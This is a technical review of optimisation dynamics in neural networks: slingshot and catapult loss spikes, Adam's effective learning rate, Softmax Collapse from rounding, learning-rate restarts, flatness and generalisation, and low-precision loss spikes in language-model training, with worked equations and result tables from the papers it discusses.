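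It seems best to use "slingshot" to describe the shape of the curves, and to identify the cause separately in each case. For a network trained with cross-entropy, the corrected loss provides a simple test, because any spike that remains can't come from Softmax Collapse. Applying this test to the parity networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay would show whether their slingshots depend on rounding, or whether weight decay and very small gradients are enough to cause them.

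## Can one large step carry a network to a region that generalises better?

A large step can move a network to a flatter region, where the loss curves less. The best-understood example is the catapult, a loss spike that plain gradient descent produces early in training when the learning rate is too high for the starting curvature. Networks that go through catapults often do better on new data. It is less clear whether the flatness causes the improvement, or whether slingshots work the same way.

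### A valley with steep and gentle parts

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates the idea with a loss that has only two weights:

½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, so the minima form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and grows as the two weights become more unequal.

Suppose training starts near the valley floor at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.35, where the curvature is 9.1. With a learning rate of 0.3, gradient descent can only settle where the curvature is below 2/0.3, or about 6.7. The weights therefore jump back and forth across the valley, at first by more each time, while drifting along it. After about a dozen steps they settle near w₁ = 1.68 and w₂ = 0.60, where the curvature is 3.2.

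### The catapult in a solvable network

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out the same effect for a two-layer network of width n with no ReLU or other nonlinearity. In the simplest version there is one training example, with input 1 and target 0. The weights are two vectors u and v of length n, the output is f = u·v/√n, and the loss is ½f². The curvature is measured by

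λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) / n

which equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum.

A step of gradient descent subtracts (ηf/√n)v from u and (ηf/√n)u from v. Multiplying out the new vectors gives two coupled updates:

f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

Both equations are exact. The first is the familiar rule for a quadratic loss plus a term that matters only when f² is comparable to n. In the second, λ falls whenever ηλ is below 4, but it changes very little while f² is much smaller than n.

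If the network is wide, the learning rate and the starting curvature λ₀ determine which of three phases it enters. When the learning rate is below 2/λ₀, the network is in the lazy phase, where f shrinks at every step and λ stays almost constant. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, it is in the catapult phase, where f grows until f² is large enough to reduce λ, and training then converges. Above 4/λ₀, f and λ both grow and training diverges.

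The table follows a network in the catapult phase, with n = 100, η = 1, λ₀ = 3 and f₀ = 1. Training can converge only once λ is below 2.

| Step | Output f | Curvature λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.53 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | 24.4 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.5 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.77 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

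For the first two steps the output roughly doubles and λ barely changes. By step 4, f²/n has reached 0.83, and the next update lowers λ by 1.49. The output also shrinks in that update, even though λ is 2.20 at the start of it, because the extra term changes the multiplier from −1.20 to −0.37. Eventually λ settles at about 0.18, below the limit of 2.

The same network is in the lazy phase with η = 0.5, and λ falls only from 3 to 2.98. With η = 1.5 it is in the divergent phase, and λ rises to 7.4 within four steps.

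The loss spike lasts longer in a wider network, because the output f has to grow to about √n, where n is the width, before the curvature λ changes noticeably. f grows exponentially, so this takes a number of steps proportional to log n. In an infinitely wide network trained for a fixed number of steps, λ never changes, which is why earlier theories of very wide networks did not predict the catapult.

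### Tests on real networks in 2020

Lewkowycz and colleagues then tested whether these phases also appear in deep networks trained with squared error and no momentum. The networks included a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST (2/λ₀ = 6.25), and a Wide ResNet image classifier, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (2/λ₀ = 0.18). In both, when the learning rate was between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the curvature fell below 2/η and the loss rose for fewer than ten steps. ReLU networks could train at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the limit in the solvable model. With tanh units, the limit was close to 4/λ₀.

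For a fixed number of training steps, the catapult phase also gave the best test accuracy in every comparison. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 512 MNIST images, performed best at a learning rate near 12/λ₀.

But comparing runs after a fixed number of steps favours large learning rates, because small ones leave the weights close to where they started. Lewkowycz and colleagues also compared runs with the number of steps set in inverse proportion to the learning rate, and finished them all at the same low learning rate. The Wide ResNet still did best at learning rates above 2/λ₀. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, however, test accuracy was about the same at every learning rate up to the maximum, and curvature was unrelated to accuracy. So part of the advantage of large learning rates in that network came from the unequal amount of training.

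The 2020 experiments did not settle the case of softmax classification. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that a small classifier can have a two-step catapult. From certain starting points, the first update raises the loss roughly in proportion to the learning rate, and the second makes it exponentially small. This happens at any sufficiently large learning rate, so the squared-error model's upper limit on the learning rate does not always apply to classifiers.

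### Repeated catapults and feature learning

*Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that catapults can recur, which makes them more like slingshot cycles than a single catapult at the start of training is. Each catapult lowers the curvature and so raises the largest stable learning rate. Increasing the learning rate past this new limit sets off another catapult. After several, a network could train at a learning rate that would have made it diverge at the start.

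Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a random mini-batch, can produce repeated catapults at a constant learning rate. Each batch has its own stability limit on the learning rate, and a batch with an unusually low limit can push the loss up. In one test, the learning rate was too high for only one training example, and the loss spiked only when SGD drew that example. In three larger networks, the learning rate exceeded the batch's limit in 95% to 97% of the steps at which the training loss rose. This statistic does not measure how often the learning rate exceeded the limit without the loss rising.

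Zhu and colleagues also split the training error into directions. In full-batch training, the spike appeared only in the five directions to which the network's output was most sensitive, while the error in the other directions kept falling almost steadily. In SGD, a single direction accounted for the spikes. Most of what the network has learned is therefore undisturbed, which explains why the loss recovers so quickly. A slingshot can be far more disruptive, raising the loss to the level of random guessing.

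To explain the better test results, they turned from flatness to features. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which shows which changes in the input affect the prediction, and averaged its outer product over the data:

G = average of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

If G* is the same matrix for the true function, the alignment is their cosine similarity:

Tr(GᵀG*) / (‖G‖ ‖G*‖)

For example, if the true function is x₁x₂ and the input is 100 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, G* has a 1 in each of its first two diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. A network whose G is the identity matrix is equally sensitive to all 100 numbers and has an alignment of √(2/100), or about 0.14. The alignment is 1 if the network is equally sensitive to x₁ and x₂ and ignores the rest.

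On one synthetic task, smaller batches gave both a higher alignment and a lower test loss.

| Batch size | Test loss | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Smaller batches also produced more catapults. In full-batch training, raising the learning rate several times caused catapults, and alignment and test performance improved with each additional one. Similar patterns appeared on real images, including house numbers and faces.

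Small batches add noise to training in other ways too, so the table alone doesn't show that catapults explain the difference in test performance. In a control with a much lower learning rate, batch size made little difference to test performance. This supports the catapult explanation but doesn't settle the matter, since a lower learning rate also reduces the effect of the noise. The alignment scores on real images are also harder to interpret, because the true function is unknown and Zhu and colleagues used a state-of-the-art model in its place. It is not very surprising that networks sensitive to the same inputs as a better model tend to perform better.

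Catapults improved neither the alignment nor the test performance when the true function depended on every direction of the input. If catapults helped simply by finding flatter regions, we might expect some benefit here too. The result fits the idea that they help a network pick out the relevant directions, which is useful only when the function depends on just a few.

### When does SGD produce a large spike?

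Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the solvable model to SGD with one example per step. Example i has a single number sᵢ as its input, a target of 0, and a probability pᵢ of being drawn. While the spike is still small, drawing it multiplies the output by 1 − ηλsᵢ². The logarithm of the output's size therefore changes on average by

D = Σ pᵢ log|1 − ηλsᵢ²|

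per step. If D is positive and ηλ times the largest sᵢ² lies between 2 and 4, a large spike is almost certain in a wide network.

In one of their examples, ηλ is 0.4, and the inputs are 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. A step on an input of 1 multiplies the output by 0.6, and a step on an input of 3 multiplies it by −2.6, so D is 0.076 and the output grows a thousandfold in about 90 steps. Full-batch gradient descent averages the squared inputs to 4.2, which gives a multiplier of −0.68, so it converges without a spike. On other datasets, full-batch training produces a catapult, but D is negative under SGD.

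A spike is still possible when D is negative, provided that at least one example can increase the output. Its probability falls as a power of the width:

(n/η)^(−ϑ/2)

where the exponent ϑ is the positive solution of Σ pᵢ |1 − ηλsᵢ²|^ϑ = 1. This is a slow decline if ϑ is small. For one dataset of three examples, ϑ is 0.102 at ηλ = 3.14, and the probability is still about 0.25 at n = 10¹². It is only about 0.005 at ηλ = 2.60 and 0.013 at ηλ = 3.95, so higher curvature does not always make a spike more likely.

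Gess and Heydecker also prove that, in this model, the curvature is exponentially unlikely to fall substantially without a large spike. They suggest making spikes more likely by using the same example k times in a row, which divides ϑ by k. The proof covers only very simple networks trained with squared error. It also concerns only curvature, so it does not show that the extra spikes would improve performance on new data.

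### How far does this carry over to slingshots?

Catapults and slingshots both begin when steps become too large for the local loss surface, but they differ in several ways.

| | Catapult | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Usual timing | Early, though it can recur under SGD | After the network has fitted its data |
| Usual optimiser | Gradient descent or SGD | Adam or another adaptive method |
| Cause of the large steps | A high learning rate set in advance | An effective learning rate that rises by itself |
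| Weight norm | Often falls during the spike | Grows in the last layer before the spike |
| Learning rate after the spike | Unchanged | Effective learning rate collapses |

The last difference matters most for flatness. With a fixed learning rate, training can converge only where the curvature is below the limit, so a catapult has to end in a flatter region. In a slingshot, the limit changes with the effective learning rate. If that rate falls from 50,000 to 7, the curvature limit rises about 7,000-fold, so Adam can end a spike with the network in a much sharper region than before.

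This may be why the network diverged after its spike when Liu and colleagues replaced Adam with gradient descent at a fixed learning rate of 10⁵. A catapult at that learning rate would have required the network to reach an extremely flat region, and it did not.

The weight norms also behave differently. Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, proved that catapults occur in a wider class of networks by showing that the weights shrink whenever the loss is large. For two-layer networks with one training example and a target of 0, the squared norm of all the weights changes by

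ηf²(ηλ − 4)

at each step, which is negative while ηλ is below 4. The shrinking acts like a form of L2 regularisation, and this may help with generalisation. ReLU networks are an exception at higher learning rates, where the norm can end up larger than it started. They still generalise well there, and Meltzer and Liu suggest that this is because fewer of their units are active for any given input.

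The catapult makes it plausible that a very large step can help a network generalise, particularly if the step changes which features the network relies on, but it does not by itself explain slingshots. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists as an open question whether the loss spikes seen when companies train large language models are catapults.

### Raising the learning rate on purpose

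If occasional large steps help, we should be able to schedule them. Smith (2015), in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, proposed moving the learning rate up and down in a triangular pattern between two bounds. He reasoned that a higher learning rate may hurt at first but help later, for instance by moving the network faster across flat stretches where gradients are small. Zhu and colleagues later found that the rising part of such a cycle causes catapults in SGD.

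On CIFAR-10, a small network trained with a cyclical learning rate reached 81.4% test accuracy in 25,000 steps, compared with 70,000 for the standard schedule. When the learning rate instead fell once, from 0.007 to 0.001, and stayed there, accuracy was only 78.5%. Smith concluded that the increases in learning rate are essential. But the comparison was uneven, because the cyclical run also lowered its learning-rate bounds twice and finished between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵.

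The gains were smaller in stronger networks. A ResNet averaged 93.6% accuracy over five runs with the cyclical schedule, and 93.3% with the best of three standard starting learning rates. For another type of residual network, the cyclical schedule was 0.1 points worse than the best standard one. Cycles did not help with Adam, where accuracy after 70,000 steps was 81.1% with them and 81.4% without. Adam is the optimiser most relevant to slingshots, but Smith varied its base learning rate only between 0.0005 and 0.002, a tiny range compared with the changes in effective learning rate during a slingshot.

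Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, instead increased the learning rate suddenly. It falls along a cosine curve, then jumps back to its maximum without resetting the weights, which they call a warm restart. The table shows the median test errors of five Wide ResNets trained with SGD and momentum for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data). CIFAR-100 is a similar set of images with 100 classes.

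| Schedule | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise decay from 0.05 | 4.13% | 20.21% |
| One cosine decay, no restart | 3.86% | 19.98% |
| Restart every 50 epochs | 4.17% | 19.99% |
| Restarts after epochs 10, 30, 70 and 150 | 4.03% | 19.58% |

On CIFAR-10, the best schedule had no restarts. Restarts helped on CIFAR-100, but the differences were small, and Loshchilov and Hutter warn that there were too few runs for statistical tests. The more reliable benefit was speed, since schedules with early restarts reached a good error rate two to four times faster than the stepwise schedule.

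Some evidence suggests that restarts move the network to a usefully different region. Averaging the predictions of three copies of one network, saved just before successive restarts, reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 4.03% to 3.51%. This was about as good as averaging three separately trained networks, so the copies must have made different mistakes. This doesn't show that each restart led to a better region than uninterrupted training would have found.

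A popular explanation is that a restart frees the network from a poor local minimum, although Loshchilov and Hutter did not claim to have seen this. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018) investigated this explanation by searching for low-loss paths between copies of a network saved before successive restarts. According to *BrachistoneLR* (2026), the 2018 paper found that several standard justifications for restarts and related techniques were not supported.

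Language-model training has mostly moved away from restarts. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) cites experiments from 2022 in which a single cosine decay over the whole run worked best. *Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures* (Mateen, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using 3,938 short training runs on CIFAR-10. Warm restarts had the highest mean accuracy, at 55.2%, compared with 54.6% for a plain cosine decay and 49.8% for cyclical schedules. However, the runs lasted five epochs, and one of the two restart settings had a five-epoch cycle, so its runs ended before a restart could have any effect. The small lead of warm restarts is therefore poor evidence that the jumps themselves help.

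### Why flatness alone is not enough

If a network's output for an input x is w₁w₂x, every minimum in the two-weight valley gives the output x, so the steep minimum and the flat one make identical predictions on all new data. The same is true of the solvable catapult model with one training example, where every minimum outputs zero for any input. These models show how a network can reach a flatter region, but not why its test accuracy would improve.

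Dinh and colleagues made a related argument in 2017. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer by a constant and dividing the second by the same constant leaves the function unchanged but can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp. A sharp minimum can therefore generalise well. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that a flat one can also generalise badly. They considered N evenly spaced training points with arbitrary labels, and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. Some network fits every label with margin m, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at most a constant times

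(N²m + 1) e^(−m)

For 100 points and a margin of 40, this is about 2 × 10⁻¹² times the constant. If some of the labels are random, the network has memorised the noise but is still in an extremely flat region.

Low curvature can't distinguish the network that has memorised its training data from the one that later generalises, which is a serious problem for any explanation of slingshots based on flatness. Before the first slingshot in a grokking run, the network fits its training data with growing margins while its test accuracy is still near chance. These growing margins flatten the loss surface without changing any predictions.

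Flatness can still indicate good generalisation under narrower conditions. With squared error and one-dimensional inputs, flat solutions of two-layer ReLU networks provably cannot overfit. Qiao and Wang obtain a similar guarantee for the logistic loss in regions where the right answer is uncertain, if the network already generalises to some extent. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which flatness and good generalisation usually occur together, but notes that the proven guarantees cover only a few kinds of network and can change when the weights are rescaled.

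A solution that generalises well sometimes has to be sharp. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained classifiers on artificial data and found that a tighter boundary between the classes could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly.

The feature alignment used by Zhu and colleagues does not depend on the scale of the logits. If all the logits double, their gradient with respect to the input doubles and G is multiplied by four, but its cosine similarity with G* stays the same. Measuring alignment just before and after a slingshot would help show whether the jump changed which features the network uses or only its confidence.

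## In which networks and settings do slingshots appear?

Slingshots appear in many kinds of small classifier when an Adam-type optimiser trains them without weight decay for far longer than usual. They are rare in ordinary training, where weight decay limits the margins and some examples almost always keep a sizeable gradient. Language models produce the rounding error behind many slingshots, but the loss spikes that researchers have traced in these models seem to have other causes.

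### Networks and data

The table lists the main tests on networks trained with cross-entropy. A "yes" means that researchers saw late loss spikes and counted them as slingshots, although their criteria differ. VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional image classifiers, and ResNet18 has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A vision transformer treats patches of an image as its tokens.

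| Tested by | Network | Data | Training | Slingshots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thilak and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | 18 arithmetic datasets | Adam, batches of 512 | Yes, on all 18 |
| Thilak and colleagues | Vision transformer | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW, batches of 128 | Yes |
| Thilak and colleagues | Larger vision transformer | All 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW, batches of 512 | Yes |
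| Thilak and colleagues | VGG11-type, with and without batch normalisation | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW, full batch | Yes |
| Thilak and colleagues | Six-layer fully connected and six-layer linear | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW, full batch | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Transformer and six-layer fully connected | Division modulo 97 | Adam, batches of 512 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Six-layer fully connected, VGG11 with and without batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | Adam, full batch | Yes, in 15 of 15 runs |
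| Liu and colleagues | Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | Adam, batches of 2,048 | Yes, in 5 of 5 runs |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Adam, full batch | No |
| Liu and colleagues | VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | Adam, batches of 256 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Language model, 110 million parameters | Web text | AdamW without weight decay | None reported |
| Barron and colleagues | One-layer transformers and two-layer fully connected | Four modular tasks | AdamW with weight decay | Yes, on all four |
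| *The slingshot helps with learning* | One hidden layer | 40-bit parity | AdamW with weight decay | Yes |

The 18 arithmetic datasets come from only seven operations, each with one to four ways of splitting the table into training and test equations. The image experiments are better evidence that slingshots are general, because they cover several architectures and a task with no hidden algebraic rule.

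The six-layer linear network's loss spiked repeatedly under AdamW, even though the network has no ReLU units and can compute only a linear function of the image. Slingshots therefore don't depend on nonlinear features. The theory of Numerical Feature Inflation relies on ReLU units to keep the mean feature away from zero, but a linear network can also have a nonzero mean feature if its inputs are never negative. Thilak and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 in their other image runs, and the same scaling here would meet this condition. Liu and colleagues didn't test linear networks, so we don't know whether computing the loss more precisely would remove these spikes too.

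Slingshots appear only when the data lets the network become very confident. Thilak and colleagues built a synthetic task with eight classes and 128 input dimensions, of which only three carried information about the class and the rest were random. A four-layer network trained on 256 of these examples had slingshots, but low-dimensional data produced none. This is probably because the random dimensions make each example easy to memorise. In three dimensions, examples of different classes may lie too close together for the network to reach large margins on all of them.

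Depth may matter less than early reports suggested. Many of the one-layer transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* had no slingshots, but Barron and colleagues list that paper among the studies that computed the loss in fp64 to limit rounding problems. In their own experiments, one-layer transformers spiked in fp32, as did two-layer fully connected networks, which have just one hidden layer. Precision may therefore explain the missing slingshots better than depth does.

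### Optimisers and learning rates

Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with Adagrad or SGD. On the six-layer linear network, AdamW and RMSProp produced slingshots, but full-batch gradient descent with momentum did not. They also trained the division transformer using SGD with momentum for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as with Adam, at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. None of these runs had a slingshot.

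SGD may spike too, since plain gradient descent did at a learning rate of 10⁵ in Liu and colleagues' experiments. At ordinary learning rates, the steps late in training are probably too small to cause a spike.

Findings on how Adam's learning rate affects slingshots seem to conflict. Lower rates made slingshots more likely in Liu and colleagues' networks, but *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* reports that spikes become less visible at extremely low rates.

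Both may be right, because the number of spikes and their height are different things. Small steps may help the whole training set collapse at once, but they also shorten the jump when a gradient returns. Counting spikes and measuring their height at each learning rate in the same network would test this.

### Why ResNet18 is an exception

ResNet18 was the only architecture without slingshots in Liu and colleagues' classification experiments. They explain this by the residual probability ρ, which sets the pace of Numerical Feature Inflation. For K classes, the mean classifier weight and the mean feature grow by a factor of 1 + ηρ/√K at each step, so if ρ changes over time, the total growth after t steps is approximately

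exp( (η/√K) × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₜ) )

The sum of ρ over time therefore determines how much the means inflate. With ten classes and an effective learning rate of 10⁵, the means grow a thousandfold in about 2,200 steps if ρ stays at 10⁻⁷. If ρ instead starts at 10⁻⁷ and halves every 100 steps, its sum never exceeds about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the means grow by less than 60% however long training lasts.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ResNet18 learns fast enough to leave the unstable region before inflation takes over. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, since ρ kept falling rapidly in ResNet18, unlike in the networks that had slingshots.

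However, this explanation came after the result was known, and ResNet18 differs from the other networks in more than how fast ρ falls. For example, its skip connections change how gradients reach the earlier layers, and so how easily the features can move. A stronger test would slow the fall of ρ in ResNet18 and check whether slingshots appear, or speed it up in VGG11 and check whether they disappear.

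### Dataset size and batch size

Many slingshot experiments used tiny datasets, mainly for convenience. Thilak and colleagues chose small samples so that the networks would fit them quickly and go through several slingshot cycles in a reasonable time. Liu and colleagues later trained on 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, always with full-batch Adam, and saw slingshots at every size.

Mini-batches make more difference. When Liu and colleagues trained VGG11 with batches of 256, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero after a million steps, but the training loss never spiked. The other examples still had a gradient for the correct class, which kept Adam's second-moment estimate v from shrinking and so kept the effective learning rate down.

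By a rough calculation, one such example per batch is enough to keep the effective learning rate far below its maximum. Suppose that one example in each batch of 256 still has a residual probability of 10⁻³. Averaged over the batch, its gradient for the correct logit is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 400 times Adam's default ε. For a last-layer weight attached to a feature of size 1, this holds the effective learning rate at about 250, compared with a maximum of 10⁵.

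If these gradients stop, √v takes about 230 steps to fall from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ at β₂ = 0.95, the value in most of the image experiments. In that time the network processes almost 60,000 examples, more than the whole CIFAR-10 training set. So practically every image has to stay above the precision threshold for a full pass through the data before the effective learning rate can approach its maximum.

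The larger vision transformer in Thilak and colleagues' experiments had several slingshots when trained on all 50,000 images, even though each batch contained only about 1% of them. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' view that, with mini-batches, the whole training set is unlikely to collapse at once except in highly structured, nearly noiseless tasks such as modular arithmetic. The vision transformer and the VGG11 network differ in both architecture and batch size, so comparing them can't show which difference prevented slingshots in VGG11. Changing only the batch size in one network would give a clearer answer.

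The rounding error still affected VGG11. Its mean feature and its logits grew rapidly late in training, and subtracting the mean classifier weight substantially slowed parameter growth. Numerical Feature Inflation can therefore happen without a slingshot, and a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that the loss calculation is accurate.

### Why slingshots are rare in ordinary training

Liu and colleagues say weight decay is the other main reason slingshots are rare. They cite a theoretical result that AdamW keeps every weight below roughly 1/λ in size, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. This limits the logits and therefore the margins.

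The limit on weight size is too loose to explain much by itself. At a typical λ of 0.01, it allows weights as large as 100, but a network with far smaller weights can have a margin above the fp32 threshold of 16.6. Stronger weight decay doesn't always prevent spikes. Barron and colleagues saw them at λ = 0.2 and λ = 1, in networks where ε was small enough to put the equilibrium margin above the threshold.

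The length of training probably matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 10,000 passes through the data, whereas the Wide ResNets in Loshchilov and Hutter's restart experiments were trained for at most 200. The slingshot experiments on images also did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping images so that the network rarely sees exactly the same one twice. Augmentation should make it harder to reach an extreme margin on every example. Barron and colleagues say that the margins in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

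### Language models

Predicting the next token is also a classification task, with tens of thousands of classes. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They trained it without weight decay for 100,000 steps, covering 13.1 billion tokens.

At each step, about 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero. Many were predictable because they belonged to fixed phrases, such as the "org" in "example.org". Softmax Collapse therefore occurs in language models, but it affected only 3% of the tokens here. The other 97% still had gradients for the correct token, so Adam had no period of near-zero gradients in which v could shrink, and Liu and colleagues report no slingshot.

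The logits grew abnormally large. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with the loss calculated in fp32 and 498 with the loss in fp64, which is more precise. If Numerical Feature Inflation had caused this growth, the more precise calculation should have slowed it, as it did in the image classifiers.

This is evidence against simply extending the theory to language models. The theory assumes that all classes are equally common, but in ordinary text a few tokens are common and most are rare. Liu and colleagues argue that the common tokens pull the mean classifier weight and the mean feature in the same direction, which raises all the logits. Inflation pushes the two means in opposite directions and lowers the logits. The rounding error may therefore have been slowing a different kind of growth, which sped up once the loss was computed more precisely. This explanation is plausible but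 rests on a comparison in one model.

Liu and colleagues initially suspected a link with earlier reports of language models whose mean logit drifted towards very large negative values, as it does during inflation. They could not reproduce this drift in models with 19 million and 150 million parameters, even with the software that the original study was based on. In their own language model, the logits drifted upwards.

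Softmax Collapse may be much more common later in a language model's training, when the model learns from rewards for its own outputs. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this rounding error affected 30–40% of tokens at that stage, often chat formatting or programming syntax. The paper describes the harm as distorted learning on these tokens, not as loss spikes, and its remedy was to recompute their gradients in 64-bit arithmetic.

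### Other loss spikes in low-precision training

Low precision can also destabilise a language model before the loss function is involved. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied what they call time-bomb spikes. In these, the loss looks normal for most of the run, then rises and never recovers, whereas a network usually recovers from a slingshot.

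These spikes also begin with a drifting mean classifier weight, but the drift comes from Adam. Suppose the gradients for three tokens are −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to zero. If Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, the updates are proportional to −1, 1 and 1, so they no longer add up to zero. Over many steps, this moves the mean classifier weight and can shift all the logits together.

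Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities in exact arithmetic, but it can in bf16, where large numbers are widely spaced. Between 128 and 256, bf16 can hold only whole numbers, so logits of 183.4 and 182.6 both become 183. The first token should be about 2.2 times as likely as the second, but after rounding they are equally likely.

Chen and colleagues varied the precision of only the last layer in models with 28 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. The loss diverged earliest when the whole layer, including its stored weights, was in bf16. It diverged later with the usual mixture of fp32 weights and bf16 calculations. Training remained stable when the whole layer was in fp32, although the logits still grew.

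Chen and colleagues also tried Barron and colleagues' corrected loss in the runs that used bf16 throughout the last layer. It delayed the time-bomb spikes but did not prevent them, so Softmax Collapse may speed up this failure without being its main cause. Chen and colleagues deliberately used a high learning rate, peaking at 0.1, and warn that the results may not fully carry over to larger models under normal conditions.

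The same study describes faster spikes, from which the loss does recover. These look more like slingshots on a plot, but a few tokens account for most of their height. In one case, the loss on a single token reached 610, compared with about 10.8 for random guessing. Replacing just the preceding token with a comma reduced it to 12.7. In a slingshot, by contrast, the loss over the whole training set can return to the level of random guessing. Adding learnable scale factors to the normalisation layers greatly reduced the fast spikes in all five pairs of matched runs.

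*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2026) traced another failure to flash attention, a memory-saving way of computing a transformer's attention layers. When GPT-2 was trained this way in bf16, its loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps. Rounding errors in the attention output tended to fall in the same direction, so they accumulated in the weights instead of cancelling. Computing that output in fp32 kept training stable, with all other operations still in bf16. Correcting the cross-entropy loss would not remove this error, because it arises inside the attention layers.

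Liu and colleagues warn that slingshots could become a serious problem as companies train language models in bf16 and even lower-precision formats. Computing the loss in bf16 would cause Softmax Collapse sooner, because the correct class would need a probability of only about 0.996 to trigger it. But standard bf16 training still computes the loss in fp32, and when Barron and colleagues computed it in bf16, the margin got stuck and there were no repeated spikes. Lower precision may therefore make Softmax Collapse more common without making slingshots more common.

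## Do networks generalise better after a slingshot?

Test performance often improves when a network goes through a slingshot, and in some runs every loss spike comes with a step up in test accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the jump causes the improvement, because many comparisons changed the optimiser along with the spikes or picked the best point in training afterwards. In the most direct test, a random jump of the same size helped almost as much as a slingshot.

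### Adam's ε and grokking

The main evidence for the claim that grokking depends on slingshots comes from the division runs by Thilak and colleagues. Runs with a smaller ε had more slingshots and grokked earlier, while those with ε = 10⁻⁵ had no slingshots and did not grok within 500,000 steps.

This looks like a dose-response relationship, but ε changes how far Adam moves the weights at every step, not just during spikes. The table shows the effect on a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷. The original division run began to generalise at about 100,000 steps, so the last column gives the number of steps the weight needs to move as far as it would in 100,000 steps at the default ε.

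| ε | Update size, as a share of η | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 91% | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 50% | 182,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9% | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 9,200,000 |

If generalisation only required the weights to travel a certain distance, the network with ε = 10⁻⁵ would still be far short of that distance after 500,000 steps. The real gap is probably smaller, because a network that moves less also keeps larger gradients. Slow movement could still explain the whole pattern without the spikes.

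The SGD runs on division have the same weakness. They produced no slingshots and did not generalise, but SGD hardly moves the weights once the gradients are tiny, so these networks may have stopped learning.

Thilak and colleagues repeated the ε experiment on other arithmetic operations and with different amounts of training data. They sorted the networks into three groups: slingshots with grokking, slingshots without grokking, and neither. Networks with both tended to generalise better than networks with neither. There was no group for grokking without slingshots, which supports their claim about training without regularisation. Some networks had slingshots but didn't grok, so a slingshot doesn't guarantee grokking. However, the groups again differed in ε, so these results extend the division result to more tasks but have the same main weakness.

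Networks trained on each of the 18 arithmetic datasets in their appendix had slingshots and generalised. This is weaker evidence of a link between the two than it seems, because some of those runs trained on 70% or 80% of the table. With that much data, the delay before generalisation can shrink or vanish, and a network may generalise before its first slingshot.

A better experiment would remove the spikes and leave ε alone, which the corrected cross-entropy of Barron and colleagues makes possible.

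### Image classifiers and the best checkpoint

Arithmetic tables have an exact rule to discover, so a sudden rise to 100% may happen only with them. Thilak and colleagues therefore trained vision transformers on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, in steps of 10,000, with three learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. In most of the 15 combinations, test accuracy peaked after the first slingshot began, but in some it peaked before.

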